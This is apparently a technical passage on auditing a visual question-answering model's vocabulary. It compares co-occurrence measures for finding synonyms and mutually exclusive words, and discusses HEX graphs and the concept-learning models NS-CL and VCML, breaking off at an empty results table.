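Many other measures compare two columns of ones and zeros. *Constructing Social Networks From Binary Data* (2018) expresses two of them as conditional probabilities. Jaccard overlap is the probability that both words apply, given that at least one does. The overlap coefficient is the larger of P(a | b) and P(b | a). The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two columns and runs from −1 to 1.

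The next table gives calculated values for some CLEVR pairs, again assuming a perfect vocabulary. It also includes the pair "dog" and "animal" for an invented collection of 10,000 objects that contains 1,000 animals, 100 of them dogs.

| Pair | θ | Jaccard | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| cube, block | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| red, green | 0 | 0 | −0.14 |
| small, large | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| red, cube | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0 |
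| small, metal | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0 |
| dog, animal | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Jaccard has the same two fixed points as θ, one for synonyms and one for exclusive words. It is better than θ for finding synonyms because it is stricter when one word is much more common than the other. For example, it gives "dog" and "animal" only 0.10. The overlap coefficient is the worst choice because it gives "dog" and "animal" a 1, the same as "cube" and "block".

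Phi is 0 for any pair of independent words, so it separates the pair "small" and "metal" from the pair "dog" and "animal", which θ barely does. But phi varies with the words' base rates when they are exclusive. "Red" and "green" score −0.14, which is much closer to the score for independent words than to the score for "small" and "large". This makes phi awkward to use for forming super concepts.

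Phi also depends on objects that neither word describes, while θ doesn't. Suppose someone doubled the number of objects in CLEVR by adding things with no recorded size or material. "Small" and "metal" would still score 1.00 on θ, but their phi would rise from 0 to 0.33, only because neither word applies to the added objects. Photographs contain many objects that neither word in a pair describes, such as the sky, for which "wooden" and "folded" would both get a zero.

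In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) compared five measures of this kind on about 16,000 features from the language model Gemma-2-2b. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent a model's internal activity with a few features from a large dictionary. They counted how often two features were active in the same stretch of 256 tokens (pieces of words) and grouped the features by each measure. The groups from phi agreed best with the directions of the features inside the model. This result favours phi, but it is limited evidence for its use with synonyms. The groups they describe are very broad, such as one for code and mathematics and another for English text, and a measure that finds broad topics well may not be the best for finding words with the same meaning.

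Cosine similarity compares two words by the angle between their embeddings and needs no table. Embeddings learned from text mostly reflect which words occur in similar sentences, so those of "red" and "green" can be close even though no object in CLEVR is both. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on GQA. For each of 98 common words, annotators picked two synonyms from the other 97. Wang and colleagues identified 92% of these synonyms with a cutoff of 0.5 on the conditional probability from OCCAM's table. They identified 76% with the cosine similarity of GloVe embeddings, which are learned from text alone, even though they had tuned the cutoff for cosine similarity on the annotators' choices.

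The comparison favours the table, but it tests synonymy only loosely. The annotators had to pick two synonyms for every word, even if the list contained no good ones. Wang and colleagues also used the probability in one direction only, so "animal" would pass as a synonym of "dog" because every dog is an animal.

Cosine similarity can also disagree with co-occurrence when both come from the same embeddings, since two directions that are far apart can describe the same images. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025) splits image embeddings from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, into component directions grouped by concept. Components of the same concept occurred together more often than components of different concepts, yet the average cosine similarity within a concept was −0.056, which is almost a right angle. The training method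 encourages this by letting components of one concept combine, so that each captures a different part of it.

### Pairs that θ can misjudge

#### "Dog" and "animal"

When one word's objects include all of another's, one conditional probability is 1 and the other is the smaller base rate divided by the larger, so the score is always above 1. In the invented collection it is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, about the same as for unrelated words like "small" and "metal". In a collection of pet photographs where 800 out of 1,000 animals are dogs, it is 1.8, and a cutoff of 1.5 would class "dog" and "animal" as synonyms.

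An auditor should therefore look at the two conditional probabilities separately. Two real synonyms with some errors in their columns might have 0.9 and 0.9, which also add up to 1.8. "Dog" and "animal" have 1 and 0.8, and an auditor who looks at a few of the objects on which they disagree will find only animals that aren't dogs, such as cats.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the same probability to test for general and specific concepts in features from image models. If "tennis racket" is a specific aspect of "tennis", the tennis feature should be active whenever the racket feature is. In a problem called absorption, the general feature fails to activate because the specific one is active. Something similar could happen in a word-by-object table. If the training questions nearly always call a dog a "dog", the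 model may never learn to apply "animal" to dogs, and the two words would look mutually exclusive. This would reveal a gap in what the model has learned, but treating "dog" and "animal" as alternatives would hide it.

#### Words that coincide only in the data

"Red" and "cube" would also score 2 if every cube in the images were red and nothing else was. The other measures based on the table don't help, since they use the same columns. Grandien and colleagues report the same kind of failure in image features, where some of their groups consisted of features that were only spuriously active together.

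Less extreme patterns shift the scores without producing false synonyms. In the training scenes where Johnson and colleagues restricted the colours of cubes and cylinders, spheres could still have any colour. By the same arithmetic, "gray" and "cube" would score 0.92 there instead of 0.46, and "red" and "cube" would score 0. A model that had learned the words perfectly would also produce these scores, because the scores reflect the colours in the scenes.

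To separate "red" from "cube", the auditor needs objects that only one of the words should describe, such as blue cubes and red spheres. The existing data may contain a few. If two words share 1,000 objects and disagree on five, those five are worth checking individually before anyone calls the words synonyms. If the data contains none, the auditor has to create new images or edit old ones. A model that applies both words to a blue cube has merged the two concepts, but if it applies only "cube", the overlap came from the data. Some researchers instead ask the model about relations between words during training, which a later section covers.

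#### Rare words

Small error rates can hide synonyms that describe few objects. Suppose that, independently for each word, the table misses 5% of the objects the word should describe and wrongly includes 2% of the others. "Cube" and "block", which describe a third of all objects, would still score about 1.8. Two synonyms that describe one object in a hundred would score only about 0.64, too low to distinguish them from unrelated words. About two thirds of the 1s in each of their columns would be errors, and the two columns would mostly have different errors.

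In practice, the classifier may treat words with similar embeddings alike, so the errors for two synonyms probably aren't independent, which would raise their score. Scores for rare words are unreliable even when the table has no errors. SMU's *A Comparison of Commonly Used Interest Measures for Association Rules* warns that probabilities estimated from low counts are very poor. If a word describes four objects, changing a single entry moves one of its conditional probabilities by 0.25. Setting a minimum count per word before looking at the scores avoids the worst cases.

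#### "Yellow" with "orange", and "concrete" with "stone"

On GQA, Wang and colleagues found a high positive correlation between "yellow" and "orange", and between "concrete" and "stone". They write that such words "can be grouped into a single concept". Neither pair is synonymous in ordinary English, so the grouping needs an explanation.

The model may not distinguish similar attributes. GQA's question program avoids false alternatives that are too close to the true attribute, so confusing similar colours may rarely have reduced OCCAM's accuracy. The overlap could also be correct, since a sunset can be both yellow and orange, a wall can have a concrete base and stone on top, and the box around a fruit bowl may contain lemons and oranges. The annotators may also have used "concrete" and "stone" for the same kind of surface, in which case the model has learned their usage accurately.

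Clear examples help decide between these explanations. If the model applies "orange" to a lemon and "yellow" to a carrot, it confuses the colours. If it makes the mistake only on amber-coloured objects, the boundary between the words is vague and the cut has merged words that only partly overlap. In either case, a system that uses only the merged concept can no longer distinguish a yellow car from an orange one, even if the original model could.

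#### Words that are synonyms for some objects only

"Clear" means roughly "cloudless" when it describes a sky and "transparent" when it describes a bottle. Suppose a model applies "clear" to 500 skies and 500 glass objects, "cloudless" to the same skies and "transparent" to the same glass objects. "Clear" then scores 1.5 with each of the other two words, while "cloudless" and "transparent" score 0 with each other. Single-link clustering with a cut at 1.5 would put all three words in one set, although the model never applies "cloudless" and "transparent" to the same object. Complete-link clustering would keep those two apart, but it would have to group "clear" with only one of them and lose its other meaning.

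The conditional probabilities are 1 and 0.5, the same pattern as for "dog" and "animal". To tell the two cases apart, the auditor can compute θ within one type of object at a time. Among all skies, including cloudy ones, "clear" and "cloudless" would apply to exactly the same cases and score 2. The cloudy skies must be included because any two words that apply to every object score 2, as "dog" and "animal" do among dogs alone.

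In features computed from CLIP, Grandien and colleagues found a general concept that covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables, a grouping they attribute to the shared word "pool". A word-by-object table has one column per word, so it can't represent two meanings separately. If a word's objects fall into two unrelated types, an auditor can split its column in two, such as "clear (sky)" and "clear (glass)", and score them as separate words.

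## Forming super concepts from mutual exclusion

Wang and colleagues form super concepts from the pairs of words with co-occurrence scores near 0. Each concept can be drawn as a point, with a line linking any two concepts that exclude each other. A super concept is then a group of points in which every pair is linked, which mathematicians call a clique.

The rule applies to words as well as concepts. In CLEVR, "cube" and "sphere" each have four words, counting plurals, so the two concepts are linked only if all sixteen pairs of words score as exclusive.

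### CLEVR's groups

CLEVR's fifteen concepts for single objects form 105 pairs, of which 33 are mutually exclusive. The eight colours account for 28 of these, the three shapes for three, and size and material for one each. Concepts of different kinds, such as a colour and a shape, are not exclusive because the scenes contain every combination. Linking the exclusive pairs therefore produces four separate groups, and every pair within a group is linked. Wang and colleagues report exactly these four super concepts. For relations, they found two more, "left" with "right" and "front" with "behind".

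A single missing link can split a super concept into overlapping groups. Suppose a model often applies "blue" and "cyan" to the same objects, though not often enough to make them synonyms. The colours then form two groups of seven, one without "blue" and one without "cyan". If four separate pairs of colours lose their links, the colours form sixteen groups of four. Wang and colleagues give no rule for such cases, and they didn't need one on CLEVR.

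An auditor could instead group all concepts connected by a path of links. This would keep the eight colours together, but one false link between "red" and "cube" would merge colour and shape into a group of eleven. It seems better to accept groups in which nearly every pair has a link and to list the missing links as exceptions. "Blue" would still have links to six of the other seven colours, so it clearly belongs with them, and the auditor should investigate the missing link to "cyan" anyway.

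### One choice per super concept

Fifteen separate yes/no entries allow 32,768 descriptions of an object. Only 96 of them give the object exactly one colour, one shape, one size and one material. Once the super concepts are known, the other descriptions can be ruled out.

Wang and colleagues do this with their Algorithm 2. It starts from each concept's score for an object, which is the highest classifier output among the concept's words, before the scores are converted to ones and zeros. Within each super concept, it gives a one to the concept with the highest score and a zero to the rest.

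Suppose a reddish-purple cube scores 0.7 for "red", 0.6 for "purple" and almost nothing for the other colours. With a cutoff of 0.5, the word-by-object table would list it as both red and purple, but Algorithm 2 labels it only red. If an object's highest-scoring colour is "green" at 0.3, the table would list no colour for it, but Algorithm 2 labels it green.

As the second case shows, the rule makes a winner at 0.3 look the same in the output as a winner at 0.99, so a reader can't tell a guess from a clear case. An auditor should count how many objects had two colours, or none, before the algorithm picked a winner. If the count is high, either the model hasn't learned the category well or the category isn't exclusive.

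For relations, the algorithm chooses between "left" and "right" and between "front" and "behind" for each ordered pair of objects. (As printed, this step reads the scores for properties instead of relations, which must be a misprint.) The algorithm doesn't compare the two orders of a pair, so contradictions can remain. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples of errors, a brown cylinder and a red cube are each recorded as in front of the other. When asked how many large matte cubes were behind the cylinder, the model answered 0 instead of 1.

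The new descriptions also make it possible to measure how different two objects are by counting the super concepts on which they differ. A small red metal cube and a small blue metal sphere differ in colour and shape, so their distance is 2. This measure does not capture degrees of difference, so red is as far from purple as it is from green.

### Determinables and determinates

In 1921, the philosopher W. E. Johnson introduced terms for properties with this structure. Colour is a determinable, and red and blue are determinates of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* lists the features usually attributed to the relation. Determinates of the same determinable are similar (red and blue are both colours) and exclude each other. Anything that has a determinable must have one of its determinates, so a coloured thing must have a particular colour. The relation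 also has levels. Red is a determinate of colour but a determinable for scarlet and crimson. Exclusion holds only between properties on the same level, so scarlet excludes navy but not red.

Philosophers dispute whether exclusion always holds. David Armstrong's counterexamples include a sauce that is both sweet and sour, and Jessica Wilson's is an iridescent feather that is red from one angle and blue from another. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Determinates vs. Determinables* attributes a more careful version to Johnson, in which two determinates of one determinable can't both qualify exactly the same entire part of an object. This version allows a flag to be red and white, because no part of it is both, but it doesn't obviously account for the sauce or the feather.

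A super concept captures only that its members are mutually exclusive. The procedure doesn't test whether the members are similar or whether every object has one of them, and both omissions cause problems with photographs.

### Hierarchy-and-exclusion graphs

In 2014, Deng, Ding and colleagues formalized exclusion for image classification in *Large-Scale Object Classification using Label Relation Graphs*. Their hierarchy-and-exclusion (HEX) graph has a point for each label and two kinds of link. An arrow from "dog" to "husky" means that every husky is a dog. A plain line between "dog" and "cat" means that no object is both. Labels without a link, such as "husky" and "puppy", can apply together or separately.

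Each link in the graph rules out one combination of labels. The arrow rules out a husky that isn't a dog, and the line rules out an object that is both a dog and a cat. If all n labels exclude each other, only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ combinations remain, one for each label and one for an object with none of them. Deng and colleagues put such a graph on top of a neural network, so every forbidden combination gets a probability of zero.

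The links in a graph can contradict each other. If "dog" and "pet" excluded each other, and "poodle" had arrows from both, then nothing could be a poodle. Deng and colleagues call such a label "dead". They prove that a graph has dead labels exactly when an exclusion line connects two labels that both contain a third, or connects a label to one that contains it. An auditor can run the same check on links from a word-by-object table. A dead label means at least one link is wrong.

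A HEX graph constrains a classifier with relations that people supply, while Wang and colleagues try to recover the relations from a trained model. Deng and colleagues took their arrows from WordNet, a database of word meanings. WordNet doesn't record exclusions, so they assumed that any two labels exclude each other unless a third label falls under both.

In their main experiment, Deng and colleagues used 1.2 million images from 1,000 classes. They replaced the labels of most training images with broader ones, such as "dog" for "husky", and tested whether the network could still name the specific class. With 90% of the labels replaced, the HEX model was right 55.3% of the time, while an ordinary classifier that treated all labels as exclusive, even "dog" and "husky", was right 52.9% of the time. With 99% replaced, the two tied at 41.5%. The researchers suggest that the false exclusion did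 little harm because most images labelled "dog" aren't huskies. For an auditor, this means a model can have a wrong exclusion built in and lose very little accuracy.

*Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, a 2022 survey, describes later uses of HEX graphs for telling similar classes apart, such as species of birds.

### Why rare words look exclusive

Two independent words score the sum of their base rates, so two words that each describe 2% of objects score 0.04. On the ideal CLEVR scores, the boundary between exclusive and unrelated pairs was about 0.15. The procedure would then link any two independent words whose base rates add up to less than 15%, which includes most pairs in a large vocabulary.

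In principle, lift separates the two cases, since it is 1 for independent words and 0 for exclusive ones, but measuring it reliably requires enough objects. If two independent words are expected to share m objects, the chance that they share none is about e⁻ᵐ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3. Finding no shared objects is therefore evidence against independence, at the usual 5% level, only if at least about three would be expected by chance.

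An auditor who tests many pairs needs more than three expected coincidences per pair. If GQA's 191,890 pairs of attributes were all independent and each had three expected coincidences, about 9,600 would look mutually exclusive by chance. To expect only one false result, the auditor needs about 12 expected coincidences per pair. The table gives the number of objects this requires when both words have the same base rate.

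| Base rate of each word | θ if independent | Objects needed for one pair | Objects needed for 191,890 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (a CLEVR colour) | 0.25 | 192 | about 780 |
| 2% | 0.04 | 7,500 | about 30,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.004 | 750,000 | about 3 million |

If each of GQA's 113,018 photographs contained ten usable objects, there would be about 1.1 million objects. That would be enough to test one pair of words at 0.2%, but not to search through every pair. These numbers are also optimistic because they treat every object as independent evidence, when ten sheep in one photograph add little more than one sheep would.

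Errors in the table cause the opposite problem. Suppose again that each column misses 5% of the objects it should include and wrongly includes 2% of the others. Two mutually exclusive words that each describe 1% of objects would then have a lift of about 0.9, which is hard to distinguish from independence. For two CLEVR colours, the same errors would give a lift of about 0.27. The auditor therefore needs a much more accurate column for a rare word than for a common one before concluding anything about what the word excludes.

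Cancer researchers face the same problem when they look for groups of genes that rarely have mutations in the same patient. *Computational Methods for Characterizing Cancer Mutational Heterogeneity* points out that most genes have few mutations, so unrelated genes can easily look highly exclusive. Researchers therefore test whether chance could explain the pattern. An auditor of word groups should do the same and leave a pair undecided if the data can't settle it. An undecided pair shouldn't count as a missing link either, because it isn't evidence that the two concepts can occur together.

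### "Pointy" and "sandy"

Even when two concepts exclude each other for reasons other than chance, they may not be values of one property. On GQA, Wang and colleagues found that "flying" and "standing" rarely describe the same object, and that the same is true of "pointy" and "sandy". They write that such words can form a super concept. This is reasonable for "flying" and "standing", which both describe what an animal's body is doing. But "pointy" describes a shape and "sandy" a surface, and the tower of a sandcastle can be both. The two words rarely coincide because most pointy things, such as roofs and ears, don't get covered in sand.

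Deng and colleagues expect that two labels picked at random from an English dictionary would usually either exclude each other or have one include the other, as "dog" includes "husky". If they are right, exclusion is the normal relation between words for objects, so finding it is little help in deciding whether two words belong together.

Schmidt, Kemp and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Nonsense and Sensibility*, discuss a related problem in human learning. People don't see blue bananas or hour-long bananas, yet they know that a blue banana is unlikely while an hour-long banana makes no sense. Schmidt and colleagues propose that people organise kinds of things in a tree and assume that each property applies to particular branches of it. Bananas are on the branch for things with colours, and events are on the branch for things with durations.

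Before grouping mutually exclusive words into a super concept, the auditor can check whether they describe the same types of objects. Alternatives such as "red" and "green" both describe cars, apples and doors. "Cloudless" and "wooden" never apply to the same object because one describes skies and the other describes solid things. The auditor can use the model's own columns for nouns to count how often each word applies to cars, skies and other types of objects. If two words share hardly any types, the auditor shouldn't group them, however exclusive they are.

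The check removes many false groups but not all. For example, "wet" and "burning" both describe logs and mostly exclude each other, yet they aren't values of one property. Someone who knows what the words mean still has to review the groups.

A model can also learn false exclusions from scenes that leave out some combinations, which a later section covers.

### Coverage as another test

Coverage is the share of objects that have at least one concept from a given group. CLEVR's eight colours cover every object, and so do its three shapes. "Pointy" and "sandy" together cover only a small share of the objects in photographs. If a group's concepts are mutually exclusive and cover every object, each object has exactly one of them, as should be the case with colours.

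Ding, Deng and colleagues (2015), in *Probabilistic Label Relation Graphs with Ising Models*, treat this as a separate kind of relation, "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive". They note that HEX graphs can't express it, because they always allow an object to have none of the labels. *Simultaneous Identification of Multiple Driver Pathways in Cancer* describes algorithms that use the two tests together to look for sets of genes in which many patients have a mutation but few have more than one.

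Coverage can also show that a group is incomplete. If "cyan" were missing from the colours, coverage would fall to 87.5%, and the auditor could see that the remaining objects were all cyan. Comparing coverage with the sum of the base rates shows how much the concepts overlap. If the sum is 1.2 and coverage is 1, the average object has 1.2 of the group's concepts.

The test has several weaknesses:

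- Many real categories apply only to some objects. "Open" and "closed" are good alternatives for doors, but they don't apply to grass, so their coverage of all objects is low. The auditor can measure coverage among doors instead, provided that something other than the two words decides which objects are doors. If the auditor counts only objects that are open or closed, coverage is 100% by definition.
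- A group can pass without being a category. In a collection that contains only birds, mammals and cars, "feathered", "furry" and "motorised" would be exclusive and cover nearly everything.
- Errors add up in large groups. If each of 50 columns wrongly includes 2% of objects at random, these errors alone cover about 64% of objects.
- Algorithm 2 gives every object a winner in every group, so coverage calculated from its output is always 100%. The auditor has to use the table from before that step.

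Low coverage among all objects is therefore weak evidence against a group, while high coverage is stronger evidence for it if the group is small and its words describe the same types of objects.

### Objects with more than one value

Many objects in photographs don't have exactly one value of a property. Wang and colleagues mention skies that are both gray and blue, zebras that are black and white, and plants that the model describes as both "leafy" and "leafless". Their scores agreed less with human judgement for exclusive words than for synonyms, which they attribute to such cases.

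These objects lead to a few wrong descriptions if they are rare, but break up the category if they are common. Suppose "black" and "white" each describe 10% of objects, and zebras, the only objects that are both, make up 0.2%. The pair then scores 0.04 with a lift of 0.2, so the link between the two colours survives, and Algorithm 2 would describe every zebra as only black or only white. Now suppose "gray" and "blue" also describe 10% of objects each, but skies that are both make up 2%. The pair scores 0.4 with a lift of 2, so it loses its link and the colours split into overlapping groups.

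HEX graphs allow no exceptions. Deng and colleagues applied theirs to 50 kinds of animals with 85 attributes, and the record for zebras lists both "black" and "white". An exclusion line between the two colours would have made "zebra" a label that could never apply. They drew exclusion lines between animals and the attributes those animals lack, so the graph rules out "black" for polar bears. But they put no links between attributes, so the graph has no general rule that one colour excludes another.

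The exceptions also have different causes. A zebra is black in some places and white in others. A sky may have gray and blue areas, or one grayish blue that fits both words. A single branch can't be both leafy and leafless, so when the model applies both words, the box may contain several branches, or the model may not have learned what "leafless" means. An auditor should look at a sample of the objects before deciding that a category isn't exclusive.

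"Light blue" and "dark blue" exclude each other, but both overlap with "blue". If all three are in the vocabulary along with "red" and "green", the procedure finds one group containing "blue", "red" and "green", and another containing "light blue", "dark blue", "red" and "green". Both are correct, because they divide colours at different levels of detail. A HEX graph can represent this with arrows from "blue" to its two shades, but it can't represent the gradual change from light blue to dark blue.

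#### Soft values

Wang and colleagues conclude that concepts that come in degrees need soft values, numbers between zero and one, instead of a single chosen concept. The sky could then be 0.6 gray and 0.5 blue. Soft values keep information that Algorithm 2 discards, but they are ambiguous. A score of 0.5 for blue could mean that half the sky is blue, that all of it is slightly blue, or that the classification is uncertain.

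The exclusion can also be soft. Deng and colleagues left open how to handle relations like "taxi is mostly yellow", and Ding and colleagues addressed this by giving each link a strength q between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the weight of a forbidden combination by q, so the exclusion is strict when q is 0 and absent when q is 1.

Suppose a classifier that considers each word separately gives a sky a probability of 0.8 for gray and 0.8 for blue. Strict exclusion lowers both to 0.44, so with a cutoff of 0.5 the sky would be labeled neither gray nor blue. With q at 0.3, both are 0.64, so the sky can be labeled gray and blue. *Geometric Relational Embeddings* (2024) describes another method that loosens an exclusion when an image has both labels, such as "dog" and "cat".

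Soft links improved accuracy in the experiment with broader labels, by 2 percentage points with 90% of labels replaced and 8 points with 99%. Ding and colleagues think that strict links made it harder for the network to recover from early mistakes in training, so the improvement doesn't show that the relations between those classes were really soft. The main drawback they list is that soft links usually make it infeasible to calculate the probabilities exactly, so they had to approximate. They also had to choose q, mostly by trying a range of values, and the best value depended on how many labels they had replaced.

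#### Parts instead of whole objects

Johnson's version of the exclusion principle suggests scoring parts of objects. Each stripe of a zebra is black or white, and each area of a mixed sky is gray or blue, so the colours still exclude each other within each part.

To do this, the auditor needs a model with features for parts. OCCAM has features only for whole objects, and going back to small patches would mix objects with their background again. Many words also describe only the whole object. No single stripe is "striped", and a part of a large cube isn't a cube. The auditor would need separate tables for parts and wholes, and a rule for when the colours of the parts count as the colour of the object. Parts don't help with Wilson's feather either, because the same spot is red from one side and blue from the other.

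#### Overlapping groups

The auditor can also accept the overlapping groups that appear when a link is missing. If "gray" and "blue" have no link, one group contains every colour except "blue" and another contains every colour except "gray". A sky that is both gray and blue gets "gray" from the first group and "blue" from the second, and a red car gets "red" from both groups.

This goes wrong for a plain gray car. The group without "gray" has no correct answer for it, but Algorithm 2 still picks the highest score, so the car is labelled both gray and, for example, purple. Adding a "none of these" option to each group fixes this, but requires choosing a minimum score for a winner. The number of groups can also double with each missing link, so checking whether the model has learned colour as a category may require comparing dozens of nearly identical lists.

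## Models that learn the relations between words during training

Wang and colleagues compute their groups after training, from the outputs of a model that has no component for categories. A developer can instead build a model that has to represent which words belong together, so that an auditor can read the groups from the model itself without choosing a cutoff for co-occurrence scores. Three systems built between 2019 and 2022 work this way, and they differ in how much information about the vocabulary people had to supply.

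### Category weights in NS-CL

Mao and colleagues built the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (NS-CL) from three parts. A perception network computes a list of features for each object, much as OCCAM does. A parser turns the question into a short program. For example, "What is the color of the cube?" becomes one operation that selects the cube and another that looks up its colour. An executor then runs the program on the objects' features. It uses probabilities instead of firm decisions, so errors in the answers can be used to correct the perception network during training.

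NS-CL has a separate space for each category, such as colour or shape, and a small network that converts an object's features into a point in that space. Each concept has its own vector and a set of weights b, one per category, which add up to one. The model calculates the probability that an object is red as

P(red) = σ( Σₖ b(red, k) × [sₖ − γ] / τ ).

Here k runs over the categories, sₖ is the cosine similarity between the object and "red" in the space for category k, γ and τ are constants, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If b(red, colour) is close to 1, only the comparison in the colour space counts. We can therefore read the model's categories from the weights, with each concept belonging to the category where its weight is largest.

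Questions that name a category provide the most direct training signal for these weights. When the program has selected one object and asks for its colour, the probability of the answer "red" is

P(answer is red) = b(red, colour) × P(red) / Σ꜀ b(c, colour) × P(c),

where c runs over all concepts. Suppose the object is a small red metal cube. The model already recognises all four properties with near certainty, but it has no idea of the categories, so all its weights are 0.25. "Small", "red", "metal" and "cube" then each have a probability of 0.25 of being the answer. The correct answer is "red", so training raises the colour weight of "red" and lowers the colour weights of the other three. The question "What shape is it?" does the same for "cube". After many such questions, each concept should have nearly all its weight in one category.

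Questions about whether two objects have the same colour help too, because the model answers them by comparing the objects in the colour space.

Mao and colleagues gave the model no programs for the questions and no labels for the objects' properties, but they did supply other information. Hand-written rules pick out the concept words in each question and mark them as properties, relations or names of categories, so the model starts with the names of the categories and only has to learn what belongs in them. The object detector was trained on 4,000 CLEVR images with marked boxes. Training also built up gradually from scenes of three objects to scenes of ten. Without this build-up, the perception network stayed close to random guessing, even on the simplest questions.

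With this help, NS-CL reached 98.9% accuracy on CLEVR after training on 5,000 images, less than a tenth of the training set. It classified the objects' properties correctly about 99% of the time. It did less well on spatial relations, which Mao and colleagues attribute to the lack of CLEVR questions that ask directly how two objects are placed relative to each other. Its categories also seemed to help with new words. After training on scenes without purple objects and then on 100 images with them, NS-CL correctly answered 93.9% of questions about scenes with purple objects, 4.6 and 6.1 percentage points more than two models without separate spaces for the categories.

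The weights are less useful for synonyms. Mao and colleagues assume that each concept has a single word. If a developer gave "cube" and "block" separate concepts, both would apply to the same object and belong to shape, so each would get half the probability when a question asked for the shape. Because CLEVR's answers use only "cube", training would lower the shape weight of "block" or make the model less likely to apply it, even though the two words mean the same thing.

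A simpler program could also sort all fifteen of CLEVR's names into their four categories by listing the answers to each type of question, without looking at any images. For example, the answer to a question about an object's colour is always one of eight colour names. Correct weights are therefore weak evidence that the model represents colour and shape as separate properties.

### Words as half-spaces in VCML

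In the visual concept-metaconcept learner (VCML), Han and colleagues put words and objects into one space. They call a relation between concepts, such as "synonym", a metaconcept. Training mixes ordinary questions about images with text-only questions about the words themselves, such as "Do red and green describe the same property of objects?"

Han and colleagues took the right answers to the text-only questions from existing sources. For CLEVR, they used the dataset's own list of attributes and values. For GQA, they used WordNet's synonym groups and its classification of words. For CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, they used a taxonomy of birds. They also started with a trained parser and object detector, and on GQA they used the boxes that the dataset provides.

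Each word and each object has a vector x, which defines a half-space, the part of the space that lies beyond a flat boundary:

V(x) = { y : (y − x) · x > 0 }

The boundary passes through the tip of x at a right angle to it. To measure the size of a half-space, Han and colleagues imagine points scattered around the origin in a standard bell-shaped distribution and calculate the share that falls inside:

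P(a) = ½ [1 − erf(‖x‖ / √2)]

Here erf is the error function from statistics and ‖x‖ is the length of the vector. A vector of length 1 gives a probability of about 16% and one of length 2 about 2%, so longer vectors suit more specific words. The joint probability P(a, b) is the share of points that fall in both half-spaces, and the probability that a entails b is

P(b | a) = P(a, b) / P(a).

The same formula classifies objects. An object is red to the extent that its half-space lies inside the half-space of "red".

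The angle between two vectors then determines how the words relate. Two words with the same vector entail each other fully, as synonyms should. If two vectors point the same way and one is longer, the word with the longer vector entails the other, as "Arctic tern" entails *Sterna*. Two words are independent if their vectors are at right angles, like "red" and "cube" in the standard CLEVR scenes. If the vectors point in opposite directions, their half-spaces don't overlap.

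Exclusion fits this scheme less well than synonymy. Two half-spaces are disjoint only if their vectors are exactly opposite, which is possible for two words but not for eight colours. If eight vectors were spread as evenly as possible and each half-space had a probability of 1/8, any two half-spaces would still overlap about 65% as often as if they were independent. Longer vectors reduce this overlap but never remove it, so VCML needs a rule for how little overlap counts as exclusion.

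It uses a small neural network for each relation. The network for synonyms receives three numbers:

synonym(a, b) = f( g₁(a, b), g₁(b, a), g₂(a, b) )

g₁(a, b) = ln [ P(a | b) / (1 − P(a | b)) ]

g₂(a, b) = ln [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

These are closely related to the measures in the clustering procedure. The two values of g₁ are transformed versions of the two shares that θ adds together, and g₂ is the logarithm of the lift. VCML keeps all three numbers and learns from examples how to combine them, whereas Wang and colleagues fix the formula in advance. VCML also derives its probabilities from the geometry of the vectors rather than from counts of objects, so P(red) need not equal the share of objects that are red.

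### Testing VCML on unseen pairs

Han and colleagues tested whether VCML could do more than repeat relations from its training questions, since an auditor would learn nothing from a model that only did that. They divided the words into two sets. Training included text-only questions about pairs from the first set, such as "airplane" and "plane", and the test used pairs from the second, such as "kid" and "child". The model had been trained on questions about images with kids and with children, but it had no information about how the two words relate.

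They compared VCML with a version of NS-CL that had similar added networks, and with BERT, a language model trained only on text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four runs. Guessing would score 50%.

| Relation | VCML | NS-CL with added networks | BERT (better of two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, synonym | 100.0 | 100.0 | 80.2 |
| CLEVR, same kind | 99.3 | 92.3 | 80.1 |
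| GQA, synonym | 91.1 | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| GQA, same kind | 69.1 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Birds, hypernym | 94.8 | 80.1 | 75.6 |
| Birds, part of | 92.5 | 97.7 | 72.9 |

On CLEVR, the images clearly help, because a model that has seen which objects are called cubes and which are called blocks can tell that the words are synonyms, while BERT has to rely on how people use the words in text. For synonyms in photographs, VCML leads BERT by 8 points, well above the variation between runs. BERT is old and its weights stayed fixed in this test, so a current language model would probably do better on common synonyms like "kid" and "child".

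For "same kind" in photographs, the lead of 0.9 points is smaller than the variation between runs, so visual information added almost nothing to what BERT could get from text. One possible reason is that many of WordNet's categories depend on what things are for, which may not be visible. Another is that the network has only three numbers for an unseen pair, all measuring overlap. Two words that rarely describe the same object, such as "pointy" and "sandy", can produce the same three numbers whether or not they are values of one property.

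The 91.1% for synonyms is not comparable with the 92% that Wang and colleagues reported on GQA. Han and colleagues measured the share of yes/no questions answered correctly, while Wang and colleagues measured the share of annotators' chosen synonyms that their method found.

Reviewers of an earlier version of the work by Han and colleagues raised two objections that are also relevant to the published version. One noted that part of the system had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and had almost certainly seen the test concepts there. This makes the comparison with text-only models somewhat unfair. It matters less for whether VCML can infer a relation, because its training included images for both words anyway and ImageNet's labels don't indicate that "kid" and "child" are synonyms. Another reviewer found the relations contrived, but "synonym" and "same kind"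 are the two that matter most for auditing a vocabulary.

### Using relations to learn words

Han and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, in which facts about words help the model to see. In one experiment, they removed some words from all the questions about images. The model learned only from text that "block" is a synonym of "cube", for instance, and then had to answer questions about blocks. In another, they used the scenes with restricted colours that Johnson and colleagues had designed, in which cubes and cylinders have separate palettes. They added a few images with the palettes swapped, along with text-only questions which made clear that "cube" is a word for a shape, and tested the models on further swapped scenes. Han and colleagues report these percentages of right answers:

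| Test | MAC | NS-CL with added networks | VCML |
|---|---|---|---|
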